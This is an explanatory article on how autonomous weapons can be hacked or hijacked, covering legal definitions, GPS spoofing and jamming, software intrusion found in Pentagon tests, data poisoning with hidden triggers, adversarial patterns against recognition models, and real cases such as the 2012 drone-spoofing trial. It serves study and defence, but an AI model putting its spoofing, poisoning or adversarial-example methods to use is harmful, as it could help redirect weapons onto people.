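# Hacking and hijacking of autonomous weapons

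## What it means to hijack an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Navies have had such weapons since around 1980, including guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Newer designs include drones that circle over an area and dive on vehicles their software recognises. An enemy can tamper with the sensors, signals and computer code that all these weapons depend on. Sometimes this only stops the weapon, but in the worse case the enemy turns it on a target of their choosing.

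In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard imagined an adversary turning an autonomous weapon against critical infrastructure, civilians or the forces that deployed it. Vignard expected the harm to continue after the strike. A military might suspend use of a whole class of weapons while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an attack. It is hard to tell from wreckage which of the three occurred.

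### Which weapons count

Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva through the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), its working draft as of 18 December 2025, characterises an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and technical parts that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those steps. A person may still set the parameters. If an officer tells the system to look for tanks in a certain valley, it still meets the definition because it picks the individual tank. Despite the word "lethal", the definition also covers systems used only to destroy equipment.

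A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person, who may be a continent away, watches the video, chooses the target and fires. From the ground, it can look identical to an autonomous one. The UN Secretary-General's report *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025) lists remotely piloted, semi-autonomous and autonomous forms of uncrewed systems, so an empty cockpit does not show whether a person picks the target.

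A weapon can be autonomous even if its operator can step in. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon waits for approval before each attack, and "on the loop" when it goes ahead unless the human stops it. Under the GGE's definition, a weapon that allows a veto is autonomous, but one that must wait for approval is not. The US Defense Department's definition, quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026), likewise requires only that the system, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Sari's example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980, which runs the whole sequence from search to checking whether the target was destroyed with no operator input during the engagement. The rolling text also includes a request that states make sure they can deactivate autonomous weapons in time, or that the weapons can disable themselves. That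 request would make little sense if an off switch took a weapon out of the definition.

The group's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, replaced "functionally integrated" in the December wording with components "operating together". Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that a pilot normally flies by hand would therefore seem to count if it also has a mode for hunting targets on its own. This wider reading suits questions of security because an intruder might switch on a mode that the owner never uses.

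The chair also distinguished between attack planners who identify a particular enemy formation, and so determine the group of targets themselves, and planners who name only a class of targets and leave the system to determine which members to engage. In the second case, the system still falls within the characterisation. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described the version of the characterisation in that summer's draft as workable and urged states not to narrow it.

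### The parts an adversary might reach

A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that waits in the air until it strikes. It has most of the relevant parts in one small airframe. Suppose an army sends one to search a valley for tanks.

An adversary can blind the munition's sensors, which include a camera and perhaps a heat imager or a radar, or present them with something misleading. The munition also usually relies on satellite navigation, which works out its position from faint radio signals. Jamming drowns out a signal so that the weapon cannot receive it, which leaves a navigation receiver without a position. Spoofing feeds a system false signals or data that it accepts as genuine, so a navigation receiver calculates a wrong position and treats it as correct. The United Nations report describes electronic warfare forces using both techniques against sensors, guidance and communications,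 and warns that the equipment is increasingly on commercial sale.

Radio links carry orders to a weapon and pictures back to its operators. An autonomous weapon may not need a link once it is on its way, and armies value it partly because this leaves less for an enemy to jam. But without a link, the owner can't see what the weapon is doing. Vignard asked what operators would do if they discovered a security flaw in a weapon that was already loitering out of contact, and whether they could repair it remotely, call it back, or at least shut it down.

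An attacker can also target the onboard software, which flies the munition, manages its navigation and triggers the warhead. Like all software, it contains mistakes, and some of them give an attacker access. Zero-day flaws, which the developer does not yet know about and so cannot have fixed, are the most valuable to an attacker.

The recognition model is also software, but engineers train it on many example images, from which it derives its own statistical patterns, instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. This exposes it to two kinds of attack that do not apply to ordinary code. Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the finished model makes errors. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model misjudges it. Vignard illustrates this with a self-driving car whose model reads a subtly altered stop sign as a speed limit, though a person would notice nothing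 wrong with the sign.

Two further parts, the control station and the supply chain, are outside the airframe. Before launch, staff at the control station load maps, search areas and target descriptions into the weapon from computers that may be easier to reach than the weapon itself. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, a UNIDIR report (Mraz, 2026), defines a supply chain attack as one that targets an outside vendor to reach the systems downstream. Militaries take much of their autonomous technology from civilian firms, and Vignard was concerned that they then add security to components whose makers did not design for it. An attacker can use a hidden entrance in such a component whether it was left deliberately or by mistake.

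In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari considered which connected equipment counts as part of a weapon. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon under the December wording. The phrase "operating together" is looser. In a network where one sensor spots a candidate target, a second confirms it and a third unit fires, the units may swap roles between engagements, so it may be impossible to list the weapon's components in advance. This raises the legal question of which equipment needs review. It also means that the easiest way to hack a weapon may be through a radar many kilometres away that no one thinks of as part of one.

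### Denial, diversion and seizure

A weapon is compromised when an adversary uses its data, software or links to gain influence over it that its operator did not authorise. This includes false readings from a distant radar, whether or not the radar formally belongs to the weapon, because the readings become the weapon's data. Mraz defines a cyberattack as a deliberate act against the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. Secretly watching a drone's video feed is a cyberattack by that definition, because it breaches confidentiality. It does not compromise the drone, because the drone behaves exactly as before, even if the watcher later uses the information.

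Compromising an autonomous weapon can have three results. In denial, the weapon stops working because it crashes, freezes, or cannot navigate. In diversion, the weapon works as its makers intended but acts on false information. In seizure, the adversary controls the weapon by sending orders that it accepts as valid.

Hijacking is compromise that lets the adversary choose what the weapon does, either by commanding it or by steering it with false information. Seizure therefore always counts as hijacking, while denial never does, even when it helps the defender. Diversion counts only when the adversary chooses the outcome, so false data that merely make the weapon miss compromise it without hijacking it. The term should cover more than seizure because an autonomous weapon chooses targets from what it senses, and an adversary who supplies that information can direct the weapon without taking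 over its controls. Some people would limit the term to seizure, by analogy with a hijacked aircraft, but that would exclude these attacks.

A malfunction differs from all of these because no adversary causes it. A recognition model that mistakes a tractor for a tank because its training images included too few tractors has malfunctioned, but if someone removed the tractors on purpose, the same mistake is the result of data poisoning. The weapon does the same thing in both cases, so observing it is rarely enough to tell which happened. Vignard also noted that systems that learn sometimes solve problems in ways that surprise their own operators, and that operators who have grown used to surprises lose one way of detecting an intruder.

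Two autonomous weapons could set each other off even if both worked correctly and no enemy interfered. Vignard recalled two online booksellers whose pricing programs, each following its rules correctly, reacted to each other until a biology textbook that normally cost under $40 was priced at more than $23 million. A similar reaction between weapons would be an accident unless somebody had deliberately provoked it, in which case the provocation might count as compromise.

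### Hard cases

**A jammed drone that crashes** has been compromised, because the jammer influenced it through its link, but it has not been hijacked. The result is denial, even if the drone falls on a house, because the jammer did not choose the house. The case is less clear when an adversary jams a drone to trigger its preset response to losing its signal, such as landing on the spot. Vignard quotes the term "behavioral hacking" for exploiting a system's predictable behavior. On a strict reading, this is not hijacking either, because the jammer issues no command, supplies no false information, and can obtain only the one response that the drone's programmers wrote.

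A false position signal can make a munition strike the wrong place even when everything on board works. If the adversary chose the place, this is hijacking by diversion. If the signal only pushed the munition off course, the munition has been compromised but not hijacked. The GGE's rolling text asks states to confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter, but a weapon that relies on satellite navigation can only determine whether it is inside that perimeter from its calculated position. If that position is false, the weapon may search the wrong valley, select vehicles there that match its target description, and attack them even though its software is applying its limits correctly.

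**An insider who edits a target list** without authority for that change has compromised the weapon, even though the insider has a password and a right to open the file. The edit is also seizure, because the list determines what the weapon attacks and changing it in effect gives the weapon an order. The insider is the adversary whether working for a foreign service or acting on a private grudge. A clerk who mistypes a coordinate has made a human error. A commander who knowingly enters a civilian target may have committed a war crime, but the weapon is then doing what its operator told it to do, and calling that a hack would obscure who was responsible.

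Soldiers who find an enemy drone in a field, fit their own radio and fly it have captured the drone rather than hijacked it, because they gained it by picking it up, just as armies reuse captured guns. If they brought it down by spoofing its navigation, they hijacked it first and then captured it. If they study its software and find a flaw shared by other drones of the same model, they can use that flaw to compromise those drones too.

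A defender who fools a munition's recognition model with an inflatable tank, drawing the munition away from a real one, has redirected the weapon without hijacking it. Hijacking is a kind of compromise, and the defender has not interfered with the weapon's data, software or links. The camera accurately recorded an object that looked like a tank, and a human gunner might well have fired at it too.

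A patterned sheet over a bus might make a weapon's model classify the bus as a tank, even though a person would plainly see a bus under a sheet. This is an adversarial example, and it works only because of an error peculiar to the model. The sheet therefore compromises the weapon, and also hijacks it if the adversary laid the sheet to draw fire onto the bus. A workable test is whether a competent person would make the same mistake from the same sensor picture. If so, the trick is ordinary military deception.

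The law of war uses a different test. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys and misinformation among the ruses it permits, so a spoofed signal is not unlawful merely because it deceives. Asking whether the deception would also fool a person can also conflict with ordinary usage. A flare that pulls a heat-seeking missile off an aircraft might not fool a person studying the heat image, yet pilots have dropped flares for decades without anyone calling it hacking. No soldier would mistake a crude tank outline painted on a wall for a real tank, so it counts as compromise if a poor enough model attacks it, though whoever painted it would surely call it a decoy.

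## False signals, software intrusion and deceived recognition models

No military has publicly confirmed the hijacking of a fielded autonomous weapon. This is weak evidence that these weapons are secure, because the victim would want to hide the weakness and the attacker would keep quiet in order to exploit it again. The public evidence comes from attacks on drones that people pilot or that follow a preset route, attacks by the Pentagon's own testers on conventional weapons, and laboratory experiments on recognition models. Much of it applies to autonomous weapons, which use the same kinds of receivers and computers.

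### False signals

A satellite navigation receiver finds its position by timing signals from satellites. Each signal carries the satellite's location and the exact time it was sent. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A timing error of one microsecond shifts the measured distance by about 300 metres.

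With a perfect clock, a receiver could fix its position from three satellites. Its clock is cheap and drifts, however, so it treats the clock's error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth satellite. For each satellite:

measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

A spoofer cannot shift a receiver's calculated position by delaying every satellite signal equally, because the receiver treats a shared delay as an error in its own clock. False signals shift the position only if their timing errors differ from satellite to satellite and still fit a single wrong place. A receiver can therefore detect a crude forgery by checking whether its signals agree with one another.

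Civil GPS signals are unencrypted and their format is public, so a transmitter can imitate them. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge. Many weapons also carry an inertial unit, which tracks movement by measuring acceleration and rotation. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, reports in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the StormBreaker, a US glide bomb, has a "GPS-aided inertial navigation unit". An inertial unit needs no outside signal, so nobody can spoof it by radio, and a sudden false jump in position will contradict its readings. But its errors grow with time, and the weapon corrects them using satellite signals, which an enemy may be forging.

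In June 2012 Todd Humphreys, an engineering professor, and students used false GPS signals, a technique called spoofing, to divert a small drone at White Sands, New Mexico. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them to try, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012). The team worked from about a kilometre away and had spent less than $1,000 on its device, according to Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012). The university called the trial the first unequivocal demonstration that spoofing could take control of a drone.

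The target was a civilian aircraft, not an autonomous weapon, and the researchers were concerned about civilian drones. Congress had just told the aviation regulator to prepare for commercial drones in US skies by 2015, and those drones would depend heavily on civil GPS. The trial showed that an outsider can divert a drone without touching its software or control link, but it did not show that the same method would work against encrypted military signals. A success rate also cannot be estimated from a single demonstration.

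It also revived an argument about Iran, which *Drone Aircraft Hijacked by Students in Test; Could Iran Do It?* (Dye, 2012) raised in its headline. In December 2011 Iran had displayed a largely intact RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's links and then spoofed its GPS, so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. Unnamed American officials suggested that it had malfunctioned. Neither the CIA, which operated the drone, nor the Defense Department explained how Iran had captured it intact, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*, published by WNCG, a wireless research group at the university.

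The Texas trial makes the Iranian account more plausible but does not confirm it. If the RQ-170 was using encrypted signals, Iran would have needed some way around them, such as forcing the drone back onto civil GPS. The drone's good condition does not prove the account either, since an aircraft that loses its link may come down gently under its own programming. Even if Iran's account is true, the incident was not the hijacking of an autonomous weapon, because the RQ-170 was a remotely piloted surveillance aircraft.

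The war in Ukraine has made electronic attack on drones routine, though outsiders can seldom check what happened to a particular aircraft. In 2025 the Ukrainian air force's regular tallies included Russian drones that electronic warfare had suppressed or that had vanished from radar, alongside those shot down. The tallies did not separate jamming from spoofing, and some of the missing aircraft were cheap decoys. In August 2025 a Ukrainian attack drone crashed in a field in Estonia, and Estonian security officials said that Russian electronic interference had probably pushed it off course. If so, the drone was compromised but not hijacked, since Russia probably did not choose where it crashed. Most long-range drones on both sides are preset rather than autonomous weapons, because they fly to coordinates that their crews load before launch.

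There is less evidence of outright takeover. In spring 2025 a video circulated about malicious code on small, remotely piloted Ukrainian drones that had been captured. The code could supposedly damage a computer that Russian technicians connected to the drone, or let Ukrainians take control of the drone once Russians had put it back into use. This claim about what the code could do is much weaker evidence than a documented takeover would be.

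Weapons testers pay less attention to false signals than their use in Ukraine would suggest. DOT&E found that US testers still test weapons against cyberattack more often than against threats in the electromagnetic spectrum, which include jamming and spoofing. It asked the Pentagon to buy more equipment that imitates enemy jamming of GPS and data links, because the Pentagon's test ranges cannot yet reproduce the crowded signals of a modern battlefield.

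### Software intrusion

An intruder needs a way into a weapon's computers and then enough authority to change what they do. The way in can be any channel that carries data to the weapon. Authority usually comes from a stolen password or a software flaw, and several minor flaws used in sequence can add up to a serious one.

Malicious code can do physical damage. Vignard cited Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by making them spin out of control. For weapons, the fullest public evidence comes from American audits. The most detailed is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

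GAO reviewed tests that Pentagon teams ran between 2012 and 2017 on major weapons under development, a category that includes aircraft, ships, combat vehicles and satellites. Nearly all the weapons tested had flaws that could have stopped them from carrying out their missions. GAO withheld the weapons' names for security reasons and described none of them as autonomous.

Two testers got into one weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and could manipulate the system. One team put up a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Multiple teams could copy, change or delete data.

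The testers rarely needed sophisticated methods. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software with the default password still in place. Just scanning a system to see what was running on it caused parts of some weapons to shut down, and the testers had to abandon one test for safety reasons. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, although a Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security because a determined adversary could spend months or years breaking in. One weapon kept out remote attackers well enough, but not insiders or unauthorised people who could physically reach it.

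The crews' failure to notice the intrusions may matter more than how quickly the testers got in. One test team went undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately making noise. In one test, an intrusion alarm correctly detected the team, but it always showed red and the crew had stopped paying attention to it. When testers rebooted another system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. Vignard's worry that an attack might pass for a malfunction had already come true in these tests.

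Repairs were also slow. One programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials blamed contractor error. Some deployed weapons can receive software repairs only at particular locations, so they may operate for long periods with known flaws.

Programme officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and National Security Agency officials replied that real enemies do not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra access helped to simulate a capable adversary. One team had only 41 hours with its system. The tests also mostly imitated low to moderate threats and left out counterfeit parts. But developers could still fix what the testers found before the weapons entered service, so GAO's results do not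 measure the share of fielded weapons that an enemy could take over.

Michael Gilmore, then director of the Pentagon's test office, had similarly found in a 2014 review that nearly all the weapons tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack, as Vignard recounted. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, a later report from the office found that red teams, which play the enemy in exercises, were sometimes finding it harder to break in. The office still judged that defences were not improving faster than adversaries' abilities. Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress* reported that a subsequent GAO review also found progress, but that some weapons contracts had unclear or missing cybersecurity requirements.

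In the year to September 2025, DOT&E rated six of 12 weapons and other military systems survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. It rated four not survivable and two partly survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. The rise may reflect better security, or just a different set of systems. Survivability also covers missiles, jamming and other threats, and 12 systems is a small sample. If each system had kept the earlier 30 percent chance of a good rating, six or more out of 12 would still be rated survivable about one year in eight.

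DOT&E's evaluators also found gaps in testing, with some tests putting networks or subsystems off limits to the cyber teams. They recommended assessing suppliers and the facilities that produce military software, where supply-chain attacks can begin.

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut staff, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The remaining staff had taken on more weapons than they could handle, some of them outside their expertise. They told GAO that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. Fewer cyber flaws in a future report could therefore mean either that the weapons have improved or that the office has missed more flaws.

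### Deceived recognition models

A recognition model processes an image as a list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. It uses these numbers to calculate a score for each category it was trained on, such as "tank" or "bus", and reports the category with the highest score. During training, software adjusts the model's internal settings until the scores match the labels on the example images. Training does not require the model to use the features a person would, such as tracks or a gun barrel, so it may rely on background colour or fine texture if these predict the labels on the examples.

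Adversarial examples work because small changes to an image can add up. A slight change to one pixel might raise a model's score for "bus" by a tiny amount. For small changes, the total effect on the score is roughly the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by the score's sensitivity to that pixel. Hundreds of thousands of tiny changes that all push the score in the same direction can therefore change the model's answer.

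On a battlefield, the adversary can alter the scene, for instance by putting a printed pattern on a vehicle, but does not control the camera's pixels. The pattern has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light and despite blur from the weapon's movement. It also has to work on a model that the adversary has probably never had access to. Researchers therefore study model stealing, in which an attacker builds a copy of a model to practise on.

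Data poisoning corrupts a recognition model during training. An adversary who can add or relabel training images may make the model less accurate in general, or may teach it a specific error that appears only when a certain mark is in view. The second kind is harder to find because the model performs normally in every test that does not include the mark. An adversary might gain access to the training data through a supplier or through images that a military gathers from public sources. In principle, a commander could also poison an enemy's model without access to the training data, by painting vehicles misleadingly for months while the enemy collects pictures of them.

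Most physical demonstrations have targeted civilian technology. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes two. In one, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked a little more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. In the other, researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and a laboratory object-recognition model classified the apple as an iPod. A person would have recognised the apple and probably read the sign correctly, so these errors were peculiar to the models.

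Neither result shows how often such an attack would succeed against a weapon. The success rate in any such test depends on how much the attackers knew about the model, how close the camera was and whether anything obscured the view. A pattern that fools a model in nine photographs out of ten from a fixed position might fail against a munition that sees the vehicle from many angles as it dives. It might also fool the munition only briefly, but at the moment it commits to its attack.

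Bad data can also arise without an enemy. *Known Unknowns*, a 2021 UNIDIR report by Arthur Holland Michel covered in the Popular Science article, examines how data failures affect military autonomous systems. Engineers build and check these systems on a limited sample of data, but conflict is "harsh, dynamic and adversarial", so the real data will always vary more than the sample. In an October 2020 demonstration, an executive at a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, although nobody had attacked the algorithm, it marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets.

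Holland Michel was especially concerned about errors that spread. In one of his examples, spoofing or bad data leads a reconnaissance drone to rate an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers who act on that rating may have no way of knowing it is wrong and no time to check it. The drone is unarmed and the soldiers decide to attack, but an adversary who supplied the false data would have influenced their choice of target. Soldiers can learn to watch for errors that testing has revealed, but testing does little against failures that nobody has seen before, and adversaries have a strong incentive to look for those.

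The American military does not know how vulnerable its own systems are to attacks on their AI. *SABER*, a programme page from the Pentagon research agency DARPA, says that researchers demonstrated attacks using manipulated inputs as early as 2014. It adds that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that the risks to battlefield systems therefore remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most experiments took place in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. These conditions favour the attacker, and they might also lead researchers to miss attacks that combine a deceived model with jamming or a software intrusion.

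DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) will pay teams to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that there are "more areas of vulnerability than just the model". He listed the sensors, the data links and the physical surroundings, so SABER also covers much of what this section describes as false signals and software intrusion.

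The plan allows about two years. After four months of preparation, the teams will spend nine months on four exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles, first measuring how well attackers and defenders perform and then refining the attacks. They will then repeat the work with drones. Bastian gave resupply and casualty evacuation as examples of what such vehicles do, so even a successful attack in these exercises may involve an autonomous truck rather than an autonomous weapon, though that would still be a much closer test than putting a label on an apple.

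DARPA announced the programme in March 2025. BAE Systems, a defence company, won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks on recognition models and take part in field tests. Kitware's work could run into 2028, by which time some of the vehicles that SABER is meant to assess may already be in service.

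## Does autonomy make hijacking more likely or more harmful?

Autonomy could make a weapon harder to hijack but make each hijacking worse. A drone without a radio link has no link for an enemy to break into, but its owner cannot call it back. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security think tank, split risk into the probability that operators lose control of a weapon and the damage it can do before they regain it. He compared autonomous weapons with similar ones that wait for a person's approval. The same comparison suits hijacking, because any weapon with a computer is open to some kind of attack.

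### The argument and its sources

Vignard's 2017 paper for UNIDIR makes the most direct case that autonomy adds to the danger. It comes down to four premises:

1. All software has flaws that an attacker can exploit.
2. Autonomy adds software to a weapon, including models that learn from data.
3. Autonomy removes the person who might notice a compromised weapon and stop it.
4. Identical copies of a weapon share each flaw.

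If the premises hold, flaws and extra software make hijacking more likely, while the lack of a human operator and flaws shared across weapons mostly make it more harmful.

Scharre had made much of the same argument a year earlier, and Vignard quotes him on how complexity hides flaws, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both reasoned from ordinary computers, stock markets and conventional weapons because neither had a hijacked autonomous weapon to examine.

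In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that automatic target recognition dated from the 1970s but still deteriorated quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. They concluded that autonomous systems needed to become more adaptive before they could work safely against an adversary. In SIPRI's announcement of the study, Verbruggen said that people therefore had to remain the "arbiter of targeting decisions". This reason for keeping an operator differs from Vignard's, because a weapon that misjudges targets on its own needs supervision even if nobody attacks its software.

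### More software and more flaws

In 2017 the chair of the GGE asked whether autonomous machines could be foolproof against hacking. Vignard reported that industry experts' answer appeared to be a clear no. Scharre cited studies that found a software industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 in the best rigorously tested code. Even at the lower rate, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. NASA eliminated errors from its space shuttle software, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre thought the labour-intensive process NASA used was unworkable for much larger programs.

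However, not every software error lets an attacker in. Many only cause a wrong display or a crash, and an attacker who finds a useful error still has to reach it and exploit it before someone repairs it. The first premise is true of nearly all complex software, but it is not enough by itself to estimate how likely a hijacking is.

It is less clear that autonomy adds software overall. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that autonomy depends primarily on software, and a weapon that picks its own targets needs code to do so. But a remotely piloted drone needs code for its video link, its control station and its pilot's terminal, some of which an autonomous drone can do without. The F-35 has millions of lines of code even though it has a pilot on board. Scharre acknowledged that a system's complexity does not depend on how much control a person has over it. For example, a munition that homes in on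 radar signals can be autonomous and fairly simple.

The second premise is better supported where it concerns learned models. Scharre described an experiment in which image-recognition networks were shown patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines, and identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Vignard added that engineers cannot trace why such a network produced a particular answer, so they cannot fully verify the network before use. If the model also keeps learning in the field, an enemy may be able to influence it after testing ends.

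Attackers face an obstacle too, because they have probably never had access to the model they want to deceive. The second premise therefore shows that a learned model adds a new kind of weakness, but not that autonomous weapons are successfully attacked more often overall.

### The missing operator

Scharre compared weapons that attack radars to show how the same failure can do different amounts of damage. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew must launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself when it attacks, so it can hit only one target. Scharre then imagined a reusable autonomous drone that carried several missiles.

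Suppose an enemy makes a HARM, a Harpy and a drone that fires missiles without approval mistake friendly radars for hostile ones. The HARM can search only briefly and over a small area, and its crew can stop launching more. The Harpy can search for much longer. The drone can keep attacking friendly radars until it runs out of missiles. If it needed approval for each shot, its operator could refuse the second after seeing the first go wrong.

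People also apply common sense to false orders. Scharre pointed out that soldiers told by radio to attack their own side might dismiss the order as an enemy trick, and could recognise target coordinates as those of their own base. Defense One (2015) called people in this role "human firewalls", and argued that testers can harden a system only against risks they already know about.

But people are unreliable monitors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, although humans were in the loop both times. Scharre blamed this partly on the crews' unwarranted trust in automation. The crews then regained control and stopped the batteries from firing on more aircraft, so an operator may be more useful for preventing a second mistaken attack than the first. Even that requires that no intruder has taken over the operator's screen, and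 GAO's account of the Pentagon tests shows that this can happen.

Learned behaviour makes it harder for an operator to spot an intruder, because the system may act oddly without having been hacked. Vignard gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In 2016 it made a legitimate move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts called "non-human".

Vignard also worried about weapons that spend a long time out of contact, because an adversary has longer to find and use a flaw. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, existed for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it. Time out of contact matters more for an underwater vehicle that patrols for several months than for a munition that flies for two hours. For the munition, the important period is the years its design remains in service, when an enemy may capture and study a copy.

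### Weapons without a radio link

The main objection to Vignard's argument is that an enemy cannot jam or send false orders through a radio link that does not exist. A Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 illustrates this.

A drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, it was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Each had a small commercial Nvidia computer, and the one in the drone that killed the civilians stored terrain images that could keep the drone on course. Investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would look for a target such as a propane tank.

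This account relies on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, who belong to one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. How much the software chose is also debatable, because a person had already picked the petrol station. If the software selected the tank, as investigators believe, the drone was an autonomous weapon under the GGE's definition.

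Jamming a control link would not have stopped this drone, and nobody could have seized it through one in flight. If it navigated only by its camera and stored images, false satellite signals would not have diverted it either. A remotely piloted drone would have been vulnerable to more of these attacks, so autonomy can make hijacking less likely.

Attackers could still compromise the drones in other ways. The computer was unencrypted, and investigators could read code that showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. Some of the drones failed to explode and were largely intact. In principle, an adversary could study recovered drones to work out what might deceive the recognition model in the rest of the fleet, although nobody has reported that Ukraine did so. The supply chain is another possible way in. Nvidia denied selling the computers in Russia but said that resellers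 offered them widely and that it could not track each device, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

The drone never reached its target. It failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, apparently without enemy interference. With no link, its operators could not correct its course or call off the attack. A link would have protected the people at the petrol station only if the operators had wanted to spare them, but they had deliberately sent the drone there.

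### A link is both a safeguard and an entry point

A radio link lets the owner recall a compromised weapon and perhaps repair its software, but an enemy may be able to use the same link to compromise it. Removing the link closes that route, but malicious code can still get in during maintenance, for instance on a USB stick. The owner can then do nothing until the weapon lands or runs out of ammunition. Scharre called full autonomy a "strange choice" for anyone worried about hacking, because it might reduce the chance of an intrusion somewhat while making a successful one far more damaging.

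Whether a communications link reduces the expected harm from hijacking depends on how much it raises the chance of compromise and how much the ability to recall the weapon reduces the harm from each compromise. Nobody has measured either quantity. Suppose, for illustration, that a link raises the chance of compromise from 1% to 3%. If recall cuts the harm from each compromise by four-fifths, the expected harm falls by 40%. If it cuts the harm only by half, the expected harm rises by 50%. This calculation leaves out a further benefit of the link, which is that it can also help when a weapon malfunctions.

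The effect of jamming depends largely on what the weapon does when it loses its communications link. Scharre distinguished "fail-safe" weapons, which then attack only targets a person has already approved, from "fail-deadly" ones, which begin choosing new targets themselves. Jamming can therefore stop a fail-safe weapon from attacking new targets, but it leaves a fail-deadly weapon firing without a supervisor. Scharre's middle option, "fail-dangerous", allows the weapon only limited force to defend itself, but an enemy might provoke it into shooting.

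The type of link between the supervisor and the weapon also matters. When Scharre was writing, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could fire under human supervision, with crews on the same ship, base or vehicle. The crews controlled these weapons through wires and could physically disable one that wasn't operating as intended. A distant supervisor has to rely on software that an intruder may also have compromised. Scharre suggested putting the supervisor in a nearby vehicle with a short-range link that resists jamming and carries little data.

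An even narrower link would accept only an authenticated order to stop. If it worked as designed, an intruder who forged the order could disable the weapon but not hijack it. The link could not carry software repairs, though, and an enemy could still jam it. A timer that shuts the weapon down needs no link and would meet the request for self-deactivation in the GGE's draft rules, but it would not stop a hijacking before the time ran out.

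### One flaw in 1,000 drones

Vignard and Scharre both warned that a flaw in one weapon may exist in every weapon of the same type. This matters even when the average loss stays the same. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 drones, a drone counts as lost if it crashes or an enemy hijacks it.

If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 1% chance of failing, the owner will lose about 10, usually between 4 and 16. If all 1,000 share one flaw, and there is a 1% chance that an enemy exploits it against the whole fleet, the average loss is also 10, but the owner will lose either no drones or all of them.

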